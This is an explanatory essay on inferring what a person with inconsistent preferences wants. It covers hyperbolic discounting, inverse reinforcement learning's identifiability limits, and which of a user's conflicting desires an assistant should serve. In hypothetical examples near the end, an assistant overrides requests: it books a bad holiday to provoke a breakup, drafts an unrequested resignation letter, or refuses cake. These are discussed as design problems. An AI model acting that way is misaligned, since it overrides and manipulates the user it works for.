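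A committee model can also fit so many patterns of preference that it predicts very little about a person unless it includes a rule for how the committee decides. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) drops transitivity as well as completeness. It shows that coalitions of utility functions can represent any preferences between gambles that satisfy the independence axiom, as long as the person finds each gamble at least as good as itself. These include Ruth's circular preferences, which come from counting motives when any two of the three make a winning coalition.

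### Bargaining between present and future selves

Ruth's weights changed between lunchtime and seven o'clock, and so far nothing has explained why. The psychiatrist George Ainslie attributes such changes to hyperbolic discounting, which many economists also use to model switches like the one from fruit to chocolate. In a simple version of his theory, a reward of size $A$ that is $D$ days away has a present value of

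$$V = \frac{A}{1 + D}$$

Suppose the pub is worth 55 to Ruth this evening, and writing is worth 100 when she hands in the assignment tomorrow. At the moment of choice, the pub has a value of 55 and writing a value of 100/2 = 50, so she goes to the pub. Ten days earlier, the pub would have had a value of 55/11 = 5 and writing a value of 100/12, or about 8.3. She would have planned to write, and on these numbers she would have stuck to the plan until about five hours before the pub.

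Such a reversal can't happen in the standard economic model, where a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each day of delay. Delaying both rewards by ten more days reduces their values by the same factor, so whichever was worth more is still worth more.

Hyperbolic discounting also suggests a remedy, which is to treat tonight's choice as one of a series. Suppose that Ruth will face the same choice five times, ten days apart, starting tonight. The present value of writing every time is

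$$100\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac{1}{22} + \tfrac{1}{32} + \tfrac{1}{42}\right) \approx 68.4$$

and the present value of going to the pub every time is

$$55\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{11} + \tfrac{1}{21} + \tfrac{1}{31} + \tfrac{1}{41}\right) \approx 65.7$$

If she treats the five evenings as a single choice, she writes. But she can't actually choose for the later evenings tonight, and she can think of a plan that seems even better, which is to take tonight off and write on the other four. Smokers often reason the same way when they plan to quit tomorrow.

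| Tonight | The next four times | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| Pub | Write | 73.4 |
| Write | Write | 68.4 |
| Pub | Pub | 65.7 |
| Write | Pub | 60.7 |

Going to the pub tonight adds 5, whatever she does on later evenings. As long as more evenings remain, she can reason the same way each time, and she will end up always going to the pub, which is worse by her present preferences than always writing. Game theorists call this structure a *prisoner's dilemma* when it arises between people. Each person does better by letting the others down, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone cooperated.

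Ruth can still have a reason to write tonight, because tonight's choice is evidence about what she will do on later evenings. If she goes to the pub "just this once", she has less reason to believe that she will write next time. With these numbers, and assuming that she will do the same thing on all four later evenings, writing tonight is worthwhile only if it makes her at least 65 percentage points more likely to write on those evenings. That is a large effect for one Thursday's choice to have, which may be why resolutions work best when people regard a single lapse as the end of the whole project.

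In *A Selectionist View of the Ego*, Ainslie thinks that this way of seeing one's choices is the most effective means of making them consistent, but that it works only partially and has compulsive side effects. If every evening is a test case, Ruth may feel unable to go to the pub even for her best friend's birthday. He compares the will to the "will" of a nation, which comes out of bargaining, and the ego to Adam Smith's unseen hand, the order that emerges in a market without anyone directing it. On this account, a person can pursue an outcome steadily even though no part of her is in charge.

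Some experimental evidence supports the arithmetic. In 2003 Ainslie and John Monterosso reported an experiment in which eight rats chose between a small drink of sugar water immediately and a larger one after three seconds. The rats were more willing to wait when each choice determined three drinks in a row. Rats presumably don't make resolutions, so the result supports the claim about how delayed rewards add up but provides little evidence about whether people bargain with their future selves.

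### Whether conflict is useful

People can also avoid some conflicts by finding one activity that satisfies several motives. In 2002, the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and colleagues set out a theory of goal systems, in which goals and means form a network. Several means may serve one goal, and one means may serve several goals. They call the second case *multifinality*. Ruth might join a running club that finishes at the pub, an option that scores 2 for health, 0 for work and 3 for company. Its total is 1.6 with the lunchtime weights, just below the 1.7 for a run alone, and 2.0 with the evening weights, just below the 2.1 for going straight to the pub. It isn't her favourite at either time, but if she signs up at lunch, she has very little reason to back out at seven.

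Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, warns that actions serving several goals at once may be rare and less efficient than pursuing one goal at a time. For example, a student who studies in a group gets company but may learn less than they would alone. His main argument, though, is that conflict among goals is useful and that designers should reproduce it in autonomous machines. People drop a goal for a while when they have satisfied it, when something blocks it, when a more urgent one comes up, or when they tire of suppressing the alternatives. This keeps them from pursuing any one goal to excess. If a designer gives a machine many independent goals and describes one badly, Muraven expects the others to limit the damage.

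He admits that such a machine would be easily distracted and could waste effort by undoing for one goal what it had just done for another. He presents no new experiments, and the evidence for one of his mechanisms has weakened. In 2016, 23 laboratories repeated an experiment on whether exercising self-control tires people out, and found almost no effect.

How well the other goals limit the damage also depends on how the machine settles conflicts. Suppose someone types 30 instead of 3 for the company that Ruth gets at the pub. With the lunchtime weights, the pub then scores 6.3, which no amount of running can outweigh. Counting the motives on each side would make the mistake harmless, because company ranks the pub first anyway, but counting also makes her preferences circular.

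Simulations provide better evidence that separate drives can help. In *Having Multiple Selves Helps Learning Agents Explore and Adapt in Complex Changing Worlds* (2023), Zack Dulberg and colleagues trained artificial agents to keep several bodily needs satisfied at once, as an animal must with food and water. Some agents had a separate learning module for each need and took the action with the highest total rating across modules. Others had a single module that learned from one combined measure of success.

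The agents with separate modules did better, partly because they explored more without being instructed to. Pursuing one need took an agent to places where it could learn something useful about the others. The advantage was larger when the agents' surroundings changed or the number of needs grew. But these agents added up ratings on a common scale, so the experiment doesn't show that conflicting drives would work as well without one.

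### When the parts count as one agent

A person whose motives settle into a steady direction can still seem to an observer like several agents taking turns. For Jørgensen and colleagues, a group of parts is one collective agent if an observer can successfully predict what the parts do together by assuming that the whole rationally pursues a goal. They applied this idea to a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each citizen had a utility function of the form

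$$U = aq - bq^2 - dQ^2$$

where $q$ is the pollution of her own country, $Q$ is the pollution of the whole world, and $a$, $b$ and $d$ differ from citizen to citizen. The countries set their pollution levels by voting. The researchers then altered the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new levels with a model that treated each country as a single agent with one utility function of the same form. They compared its errors with those of a forecaster who expects nothing to change.

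| Voting rule | How it settles disagreement | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | The level with the highest total value to citizens wins, and citizens pay for the costs that their votes impose on others | 95.0% lower |
| Median | The middle vote wins | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | One citizen, picked at random, decides | 9.3% higher |

The citizens were equally rational under all three rules, but a country behaved like a single agent only when the rule combined everyone's preferences in a regular way. By the same reasoning, modeling Ruth as one agent would be a mistake if she acted each evening on whichever motive happened to come to mind.

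The simulation was an easy case in two respects. First, adding up the citizens' utility functions produces another function of the same form, so it's not surprising that a single-agent model does very well when the rule picks the highest total. Second, the citizens of a country disagree only about how much pollution to allow. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority preferences can't form a cycle when voters each have a favourite point on a line and like other points less the further away they are. His result doesn't cover a choice between running, writing and the pub, because those options don't lie along such a line.

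Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some collections of parts can't make up an agent. If each part has a fixed policy, which it would keep even if the rest of the system started working differently, then the whole can't adapt to such changes and fails their test for being a non-trivial agent, provided that the simplified model doesn't lump together situations that the parts can tell apart. If Ruth consisted only of fixed routines for running, writing and drinking, she would have no goals as a whole person, however well the routines fitted together. But she stops going to her old pub when her friends start meeting at a different one, so her drinking isn't a fixed routine.

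## Whether behaviour can reveal what an inconsistent person wants

Ruth changes pubs when her friends do, which gives an observer some reason to think she has goals as a whole person. Working out what those goals are is a separate task. Researchers who want machines to help people have mostly tried to do this with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward function that explains a record of someone's behaviour.

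The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in 2000. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists had independently developed much the same mathematics. Both fields have had practical successes. Denmark has taxed new cars very heavily for so long that there were no data on how Danes behave when the tax is low. Economists inferred Danish drivers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, and used these to predict the effects of a lower one. Google Maps researchers inferred people's route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

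Drivers' goals are easy to infer from their behaviour, because most drivers want to get where they are going. Ruth's smoking is harder to interpret, because the conclusion depends on what the observer assumes about her.

### Noisy rationality

The usual assumption is noisy rationality. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value to a person of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, including its later consequences. The probability that she takes the action is then proportional to $\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a))$, or in full

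$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\,Q(s,a'))}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably Ruth picks the better option. Suppose a cigarette after dinner is worth 2 to her and going without is worth 0. If $\beta$ is 0, she chooses at random and smokes on half of her evenings. If $\beta$ is 1, she smokes on 88 percent of them, and if it is 3, on 99.8 percent.

An observer can use the formula in reverse, working from choices back to values. If Ruth smokes on 88 evenings out of 100, he concludes that $\beta$ times the gap in value is 2. He can't tell a reliable chooser with a small gap from an unreliable one with a large gap, but this matters little because the unit of utility is arbitrary. Economists interpret the same formula differently. They assume that people choose perfectly, and that their choices look random only because the observer can't see everything that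 affects them.

Both accounts imply that a person likes best whatever she does most often. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) object to this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, using an example much like Ruth. They point out that a model could accurately predict the behaviour of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, yet fail to identify what she values.

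### Splitting a person into a planner and a reward

Could an observer drop the assumption and learn how a person chooses at the same time as learning what she wants? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone will not let him. They describe a person as a pair. One half is a reward function $R$, which is what she wants. The other is a *planner* $p$, which stands for everything that turns her wants into conduct, including her biases and blunders. Mathematically, a planner takes in a reward function and returns a policy. If $\pi$ is her actual policy, a pair fits her when

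$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the best case for the observer, in which he already knows Ruth's complete policy, $\pi$, and so can predict what she would do in any situation. Even then, every reward function fits her behaviour, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. For example, Ruth might care only about the number of pigeons in Trafalgar Square, but be so bad at pursuing this that she lives exactly as she does.

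Inverse reinforcement learning has milder ambiguities, which more observation can often reduce. If an observer can't tell whether Ruth visits her mother's town for her mother or for the sea air, he can wait until her mother moves inland and see where Ruth goes. Waiting doesn't help with the ambiguity discussed here, because the observer already knows Ruth's whole policy, including what she would do if her mother moved.

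Acting on the inference is risky. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an assistant does, it can't rule out a reward function under which its shortfall from the best policy is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Four readings of a smoker

Ruth buys a packet of cigarettes a day and walks to the petrol station when the corner shop is shut. She tells her friends that she wants to quit. Every few months she throws a full packet in the bin, and the next morning she buys another. At least four planner-reward pairs, each combining a set of desires with a way of acting on them, could explain all of this behaviour.

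| Reading | What she wants | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | To smoke, to talk about quitting, and to bin a packet now and then | Always picks the best option | Cheaper cigarettes |
| Fully anti-rational | The opposite of everything she does | Always picks the worst option | Stopping her from doing what she tries to do |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows fixed routines | Nothing |
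| Weak-willed | To have stopped smoking | Plans well, but gives in when a cigarette is near | Patches, or a longer walk to the shop |

Ruth's words can't settle what she wants, because talking is part of her policy and each reading has to explain it too. If she is rational, she says what she does because she enjoys the sympathy. If she is anti-rational, she says it because she would rather say anything else. If she is indifferent, she says it out of habit, and she means it only if she is weak-willed.

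The formula for noisy rationality makes the same prediction under both of the opposite readings. If a cigarette is worth 2 and $\beta$ is 1, Ruth smokes on 88 percent of evenings. If a cigarette is worth −2 and $\beta$ is −1, meaning she tends to choose whatever is worse for her, the two minus signs cancel and she still smokes on 88 percent of evenings. We therefore could not tell which reading is right from a record of her evenings, however long.

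This hardly matters for the predictive claim, since she is at the petrol station at the same hour under all four readings. But an assistant that acted on the wrong reading could do her real harm.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Nearly everyone would choose the weak-willed reading, and the other three look contrived. Scientists often face several theories that fit the data equally well, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that the rule fails here. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue as follows:

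1. Anyone who has a pair that fits Ruth can work out her policy by feeding the reward function to the planner. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The contrived pairs need little more than the policy. For the indifferent reading, the program describes her policy and adds that she wants nothing. For the rational one, it gives her a point for each thing the policy does, the trick that also shows that any behaviour maximises something. For the anti-rational one, it adds two minus signs.
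3. The contrived pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits can be.
4. The pair that most people would accept has to contain more. It has to record where Ruth's conduct falls short of her wants, and by how much.

They argue for the last step but label it a conjecture. They argue partly that describing a bias takes a lot of detail. If irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay, an accurate planner has to specify how much the numbers sway each person, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. They also observe that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

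The conjecture may be wrong. Perhaps the shortest way to record everything Ruth does is to list her motives and weaknesses and let a computer work out the rest. The sensible pair would then be about as simple as the contrived ones. It could not be much simpler, because the contrived pairs are never more than a few lines longer than the simplest pair that fits. An observer who relied on simplicity would therefore still have no reason to prefer the sensible pair.

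The sensible pair also has an opposite, in which all of Ruth's values are reversed and the planner reverses them back before choosing what to do. This pair fits her behaviour just as well, and its description is barely longer. So even if simplicity did rule out the contrived pairs, it couldn't tell an assistant whether to help Ruth get what she wants or the reverse.

The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible pair of planner and reward, while every other pair needs pages of code. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, such as adding a minus sign, have short programs. They also conclude that the problem would remain if we counted a program's running time as well as its length, or required the planner and reward to be about equally complicated.

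### What the replies assume

Armstrong and Mindermann think an observer needs some *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, but might still learn the rest from data once he has a few of them. Each of the obvious replies to their theorem relies on such an assumption, which doesn't come from behaviour.

An observer can appeal to human nature and assume that people like food, warmth and company, and that on the whole they are fairly good at getting what they like. This rules out the anti-rational Ruth and the Ruth who counts pigeons. One could defend the assumption on evolutionary grounds, since animals that sought out hunger would have left few descendants. But it doesn't settle the hardest question, which is whether a woman smokes because she likes it or because she can't resist it. In either case, she may be fairly good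 at getting what she wants in the rest of her life.

Asking Ruth what she wants also requires assumptions. Anyone who believes her when she says she wants to quit assumes that she is sincere and knows her own mind, but experiments on choice blindness show that sincere people can be wrong about their reasons. The listener also has to decide which of her statements to believe. At breakfast she says she wants to stop, and at the bus stop she says she would kill for a cigarette. If the listener attributes the second remark to craving and takes the first at face value, he has already adopted the weak-willed reading. What people say about their own rationality can change too. In a 1974 study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which answer was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

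Examining how people think seems more promising than observing only what they do, because two people can behave identically for different reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one hand could beat hers, and Bob is betting as though he has it. She calls. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, though the desires are opposite. If Alice were a computer program, a reader could see from the code whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when it expects to win or when it expects to lose.

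This works only if the labels in the code mean what they seem to mean, and brains have no such labels. Neuroscientists first have to decide which brain activity counts as wanting something and which counts as expecting it. They might look for activity that occurs when people get things they want, but then they must already know what some people want. Brain data could still rule out some planners. For example, the indifferent reading would seem implausible if scans showed Ruth weighing up each cigarette.

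The best reply is probably that people solve this problem every day. Ruth's friends all think she is weak-willed, and none of them thinks she is trying to make herself miserable. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but observe that their theorem applies to human observers too. If people agree about each other's wants, they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. A designer could try to copy those assumptions into a machine. The machine would then identify what Ruth wants by the standards of people like her friends, which may be all that anyone means by identifying it. But it would also repeat her friends' mistakes, and the standards vary. A 1984 study by Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

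### Programs that allow for temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues built some of these assumptions into a program that simulates people looking for lunch on a small grid of streets. One takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, but it leads past a doughnut shop, and she goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she would have gone to another branch nearer her starting point. Her route therefore doesn't fit a consistent preference for either place, but it does fit someone who discounts the future hyperbolically and doesn't foresee the temptation. A walker who foresees it takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

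The program models many possible people, who differ in how much they like each restaurant, what they believe about opening hours, how steeply they discount the future, whether they foresee their own temptations, and how noisy their choices are. It calculates how probable the observed route would be for each person, then uses Bayes' rule to work out which of them the walker is likely to be. In one test, the walker ate doughnuts two times out of three. The program gave a 59 percent probability that she preferred the café, whereas a program that allowed only for random noise would infer that she preferred doughnuts.

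Evans and colleagues judged such answers by comparing them with people's. After seeing evidence that the walker liked the café, 120 people rated explanations of the two routes and gave temptation the highest rating. Other people, who had no such evidence, more often wrote that she didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop or just liked the other one better. But when 50 people were asked what the walker with the three lunches preferred, only 54 percent chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. The program's answer matched the majority's, but people were so evenly split that this is weak evidence that the answer was right. The result does suggest that many people don't assume that someone values most what she chooses most often.

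This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because Evans and colleagues made assumptions when they decided which kinds of people to include in the program. They left out, for example, a walker who always picks the worst lunch.

### When the model of the bias is right

Suppose that an observer has somehow learned exactly how a person's choices go wrong. He may still be unable to tell what she wants. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a value of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, one step after another, while going home is worth 0. She divides a reward that is $t$ steps away by $1+t$. At the start, joining and then exercising is worth

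$$-1 - \tfrac{16}{2} + \tfrac{30}{3} = 1$$

so she joins. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home.

Suppose a second person discounts in the same way, likes being a gym member (1), mildly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets nothing from its benefits (0). Joining is worth 1 to her at the start, and exercising is worth −1 once she has joined. These numbers match the first woman's, so both women join and then go home without exercising, and under noisy rationality they also make mistakes equally often. But the first would be much better off if someone got her to exercise, since without discounting the whole plan is worth 13 to her, while the second is better off joining and staying at home.

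Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly any set of circumstances, whatever the true reward function is. There is always a different reward function that produces exactly the same behaviour in a hyperbolic discounter but makes a different course of action best for someone who discounts consistently. Unlimited data and a correct model of the bias don't remove the problem, but new circumstances might. For example, an observer could offer both women membership of a gym that is about to close and see who still wants to join.

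### When the model of the bias is wrong

Nobody has an exact model of how Ruth chooses, so it matters how badly a slightly wrong model can mislead an observer. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who assumes perfect rationality has no guarantee of a correct answer if Ruth departs from it at all. Assuming noisy rationality is safer. If the observer is right about the other parts of the model, he can have the wrong $\beta$ and still rank her possible policies correctly. He will also correctly identify the best policy for her as long as she takes the best action in each situation more often than any other. But the weak-willed Ruth mostly does the worse thing after dinner, so this last guarantee does not cover her.

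Mistakes about how much Ruth discounts the future can be worse. Suppose she values tomorrow's rewards at 95 percent of today's. She is then indifferent about giving up 950 today to get 1,000 tomorrow. An observer who thinks the figure is 94 percent will infer from her indifference that tomorrow's reward is worth about 1,011. The error is small as a percentage, but it is much larger than any other want worth 1 or 2. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that the inferred reward function can be almost unrelated to the real one, however close the assumed discount rate is to the true one.

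This result concerns the worst case, and real wants may rarely consist of huge amounts that nearly cancel out. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the trouble, provided the true one is not excluded. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also find that tiny biases can cause enormous errors if designed to do so, but they prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Better psychology would then reliably lead to better inferences. Skalse and Abate reply that the proof measures error by the numerical distance between reward functions, and that two functions can be very close by this measure yet lead to opposite choices. They also object that the proof assumes a single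 reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true.

Simulations better show what happens in ordinary cases. *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021) compares an observer who knows a simulated person's bias with one who assumes noisy rationality. The wrong assumption harmed the observer's inferences far more than the biases themselves did. For example, someone who looks only a few steps ahead may walk to a small reward because she hasn't noticed a large one further off. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that she values the small reward nearly as much as the large one.

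Some biases even made inference easier when the observer knew about them. For example, if the walker who gave in to doughnuts had gone straight to the café, an observer would have learned only that she preferred it. From her detour, the observer can also infer that she prefers it only slightly.

People's biases and tastes can also change while someone is studying them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling people's mistakes assume that a person's policy stays fixed. If Ruth's interest in living abroad changed between the ages of twenty-five and thirty-five, such a method would model her as moderately interested throughout and treat the change in her choices as noise.

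### Language models' estimates of what people want

A newer approach is to ask a language model. These models are trained on an enormous amount of people's writing about what others want, so they may have learned the assumptions that Ruth's friends share. Several recent systems give a language model a short description of a person's preferences, ask it how much that person would pay for various things, and fit a utility function to the answers.

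*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Cornell University, tested whether such answers fit any single utility function. The researchers asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms: the most a person would pay for an item, and how far the price of one offer would have to change before that person liked it exactly as much as another. Suppose a model estimates that Ruth would pay up to $120 for one hotel room and $150 for a better one. If both cost $100, it should also estimate that the price of the better room could rise by $30 before she stopped preferring it.

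The researchers put 300 questions to each of six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and asked each question 15 times to separate lasting conflicts from random variation. They then found the utility function that best fit each model's average answers, with no limit on the value it could give each item. For every model, even this function left conflicts too large to be explained by chance. The typical error was 2 to 6 percent of the price for flights and apartments, but 19 to 45 percent for hotels.

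Depending on the model, 1 to 6 of the 48 pairs of offers produced an outright reversal, in which the two kinds of question led to different preferred offers. In those cases, a booking program would choose a different room for Ruth depending on how its programmer had worded the question. The students who chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot made much the same kind of reversal.

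Ford and colleagues assume that the value of an offer is the value of the item minus its price, which might not hold for someone on a tight budget. They also didn't collect answers from people, so they can't say whether the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for. If Ruth's own answers conflicted in the same places, a model that imitated her perfectly would fail their test.

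## Which of a person's conflicting wants a designer should count

Even if an AI assistant could learn all of Ruth's motives and how strong each one is, its designer would still have to decide what it should do when those motives conflict. According to the normative claim, a designer should serve the goals an observer has found, but this is little help if those goals conflict.

Imagine that Ruth goes on a diet and lets an AI assistant do her food shopping. On Sunday she tells it to keep sweets out of the flat, whatever she says later. On Wednesday, after a bad shift, she tells it to send a bar of chocolate straight away. Every week she also takes a lemon cake to her mother's, from a standing order she hasn't thought about for years. She is dieting partly for her health, but mostly to be slimmer than her sister at a family wedding in June. The assistant knows this, though Ruth would deny it.

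### Three meanings of "what she wants"

*The self-unalignment problem* (Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, 2023) uses a simple model of a person as a set of parts with different goals. The parts may or may not resemble agents. They share a picture of the world, and an aggregation rule turns what they want into action. The parts and the rule together are roughly the person's goal-system. "What she wants" could then mean what her rule produces, what the separate parts want, or what a better, *Pareto optimal* rule would produce from the same parts. Under a Pareto optimal rule, no part could get more of what it wants without another getting less.

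| Meaning of "what she wants" | What the assistant does on Wednesday |
|---|---|
| The result of her own rule | Sends the chocolate, since that is what she decided |
| What each part wants | Has two opposite orders and no way to choose between them |
| The result of a better rule | Works out a deal, such as a small bar every Wednesday and nothing sweet on other days |

An assistant that follows Ruth's own rule will neglect any motive that the rule tends to leave out. It may also learn to change her motives. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine someone who asks for help to be more productive at work. An assistant that did exactly what that person asked might make them care less about friends, family, sport and art, because that would free up a lot of attention.

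A better rule can lead the assistant to do something very different from what was requested. In another of their examples, someone asks for a nice holiday destination for herself and her partner. The assistant simulates years of her inner debate, concludes that she really wants to leave him, and books somewhere horrible to provoke a row. By similar reasoning, Ruth's assistant might trace her cravings to her bad shifts and respond to her request for chocolate by drafting a letter of resignation.

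A Pareto optimal rule can also put some motives at a disadvantage. Kulveit and Hadshar cite a theorem by Andrew Critch about a machine that serves several parties with different beliefs. If the machine's policy is Pareto optimal, it must over time give priority to whichever party's beliefs best predict what the machine observes. If Ruth's motives came with their own beliefs, her craving would gain influence, because its beliefs about how chocolate will taste are nearly always right. Her concern for her health would lose influence, because it rests on guesses about her sixties, which predict poorly.

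### Counting only the desires she endorses

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew attention to second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, give the example of Mary, who wants to eat cake but wishes she didn't. Frankfurt was writing about free will and what makes someone a person, but a designer could use his distinction to build an assistant that serves the desires a person wants to have and disregards the ones she would rather be without. Such an assistant would refuse to order cake for Mary.

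Scott Alexander has defended something close to this rule. He once wrote that conscious minds are potentially rational and informed by morality, that unconscious minds aren't, and that nobody needs to care what the unconscious ones think. Robin Hanson and others objected that this was biased, and that the fair solution was a compromise between the two. Alexander replied that a compromise needs a partner who can understand a deal and keep it. He compared an urge to a tornado, which can't agree to destroy a few sham villages and spare the real ones. He also thinks that urges like the dieter's aren't really preferences, because they disappear when the situation changes. He tried to show this with his imaginary buttons.

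He would still give in to urges sometimes, just as foresters allow small, controlled fires to prevent larger ones. An assistant that followed this advice might occasionally send Ruth a little chocolate so that she doesn't end up buying three bars at the petrol station.

Some of Alexander's readers disagreed with him about how urges work. One had bargained with their own urges and found that this sometimes worked when other methods had failed. Another argued that people's conscious moral principles are only guesses at what their intuitions will accept. When a philosopher derives something repugnant from a theory they hold, they usually revise the theory and keep the intuition. A third pointed out that people disown many desires only temporarily. They may disown the desire to browse a favourite website just before a job interview but welcome it afterwards. If Ruth's craving is like that, she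 may disown it in May but enjoy it in July, when the wedding is over.

Carlsmith asks why a desire about another desire should outrank it, when both are only desires. Many second-order desires are no more considered than first-order ones, so careful thought can't always justify the ranking. For example, people pick up the wish to be a different sort of person from magazines as easily as they pick up a taste for chocolate.

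The rule gives an odd result for the diet too. Ruth endorses dieting but would disown her main reason for it, which is rivalry with her sister. If the assistant disregards that rivalry, only her milder concern for her health remains, which might justify eating a bit less chocolate but not the strict diet she asked for on Sunday.

### Trusting one system in the brain

Muehlhauser (2012), in *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, hoped that neuroscience might show which of a person's conflicting wants to count. He relied on a theory that three brain systems assign values to actions, and that people break the axioms of rational choice because these systems disagree.

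- The *model-based* system predicts what each action will lead to and values the results.
- The *model-free* system stores how well each action has paid off, without any record of why. If an animal has learned to press a lever for cheese and someone then poisons the cheese, this system still favours pressing.
- The *Pavlovian* system produces built-in responses, such as approaching food. Animals do this even in an experiment where the food recedes as they approach and comes closer when they back away.

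Muehlhauser thought he might, on reflection, accept the model-based system as the source of his values and dismiss the other two as simpler approximations to it. If that system contained a coherent utility function, the designer would have a definite goal to serve. He added that nobody knew whether it contained one, or how the three systems interacted.

Yudkowsky was suspicious of the idea of keeping only the coherent system because it was so convenient. It sounded like the right answer and would make extrapolating people's wishes much easier, but he expected somebody to point out afterwards that "love and friendship" had been in the discarded systems. In a smaller case, Ruth orders her lemon cake out of habit, so if habits don't count, the assistant can cancel it as unnecessary sugar.

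A reader of the essay worried that people get much of their fun from instinct and habit, so a world built to fit their plans might be rather joyless. Another observed that natural selection acted only on the combined output of the three systems, so it gives us no reason to trust any one of them alone.

The proposal doesn't even settle the case of Wednesday's order. Opening an app, picking a bar and paying for fast delivery is planned behaviour that relies on an accurate prediction of how the chocolate will taste, so the model-based system may fully support it. The theory has also become less clear-cut. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues accept that habits and goal-directed behaviour depend on separable brain circuits, but argue that researchers were too quick to equate habits with model-free learning and goal-directed behaviour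 with model-based learning.

### What she would want if she knew more

Perhaps the assistant should count the wants Ruth would have if she were better informed, rather than her present ones. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not really help him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would have chosen his *volition*.

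He then went much further, proposing that a superintelligent machine should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It should act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Although the proposal covers all of humanity, the extrapolation begins with individuals, and Muehlhauser and Helm list several attractions that would apply to one person. For instance, reflection might remove contradictions among her preferences, and a machine that followed her reflective values would leave her room to improve morally.

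Yudkowsky named three measures of how extrapolation could go wrong. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone won't want a banana if he gets one but will complain if he doesn't. Ruth's wishes about the chocolate are muddled because she will regret it if it comes and be furious if it doesn't.

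He also gave two pieces of advice that conflict when applied to Wednesday. He wrote that people helping a friend should not extrapolate beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because they predict badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept that. So the assistant should send the bar if it reminds Ruth of what she said on Sunday and she answers that she remembers.

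But Yudkowsky meant this rule for humans and thought that machines needed different precautions. One was that a machine should give a distant extrapolation of our wants more weight when it counts against an action than when it favors one. If our distant extrapolated selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, a machine should prevent people from destroying cheesecakes, but it shouldn't fill our lives with them. On this principle, a wiser Ruth's predictable regret would be a reason to block the chocolate.

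There may also be no single set of values that Ruth would reach by reflecting. Carlsmith, who has some sympathy for the view that a person's values are the ones she would hold after ideal reflection, argued in 2021 that the result could depend on the path her reflection took. If Ruth read a memoir by a woman who spent her twenties hating her body, and then a book about diabetes, she might end up relaxed about her weight, whereas reading them in the opposite order might leave her strict about it. Each version of Ruth would think the other had drawn the wrong lesson from the books.

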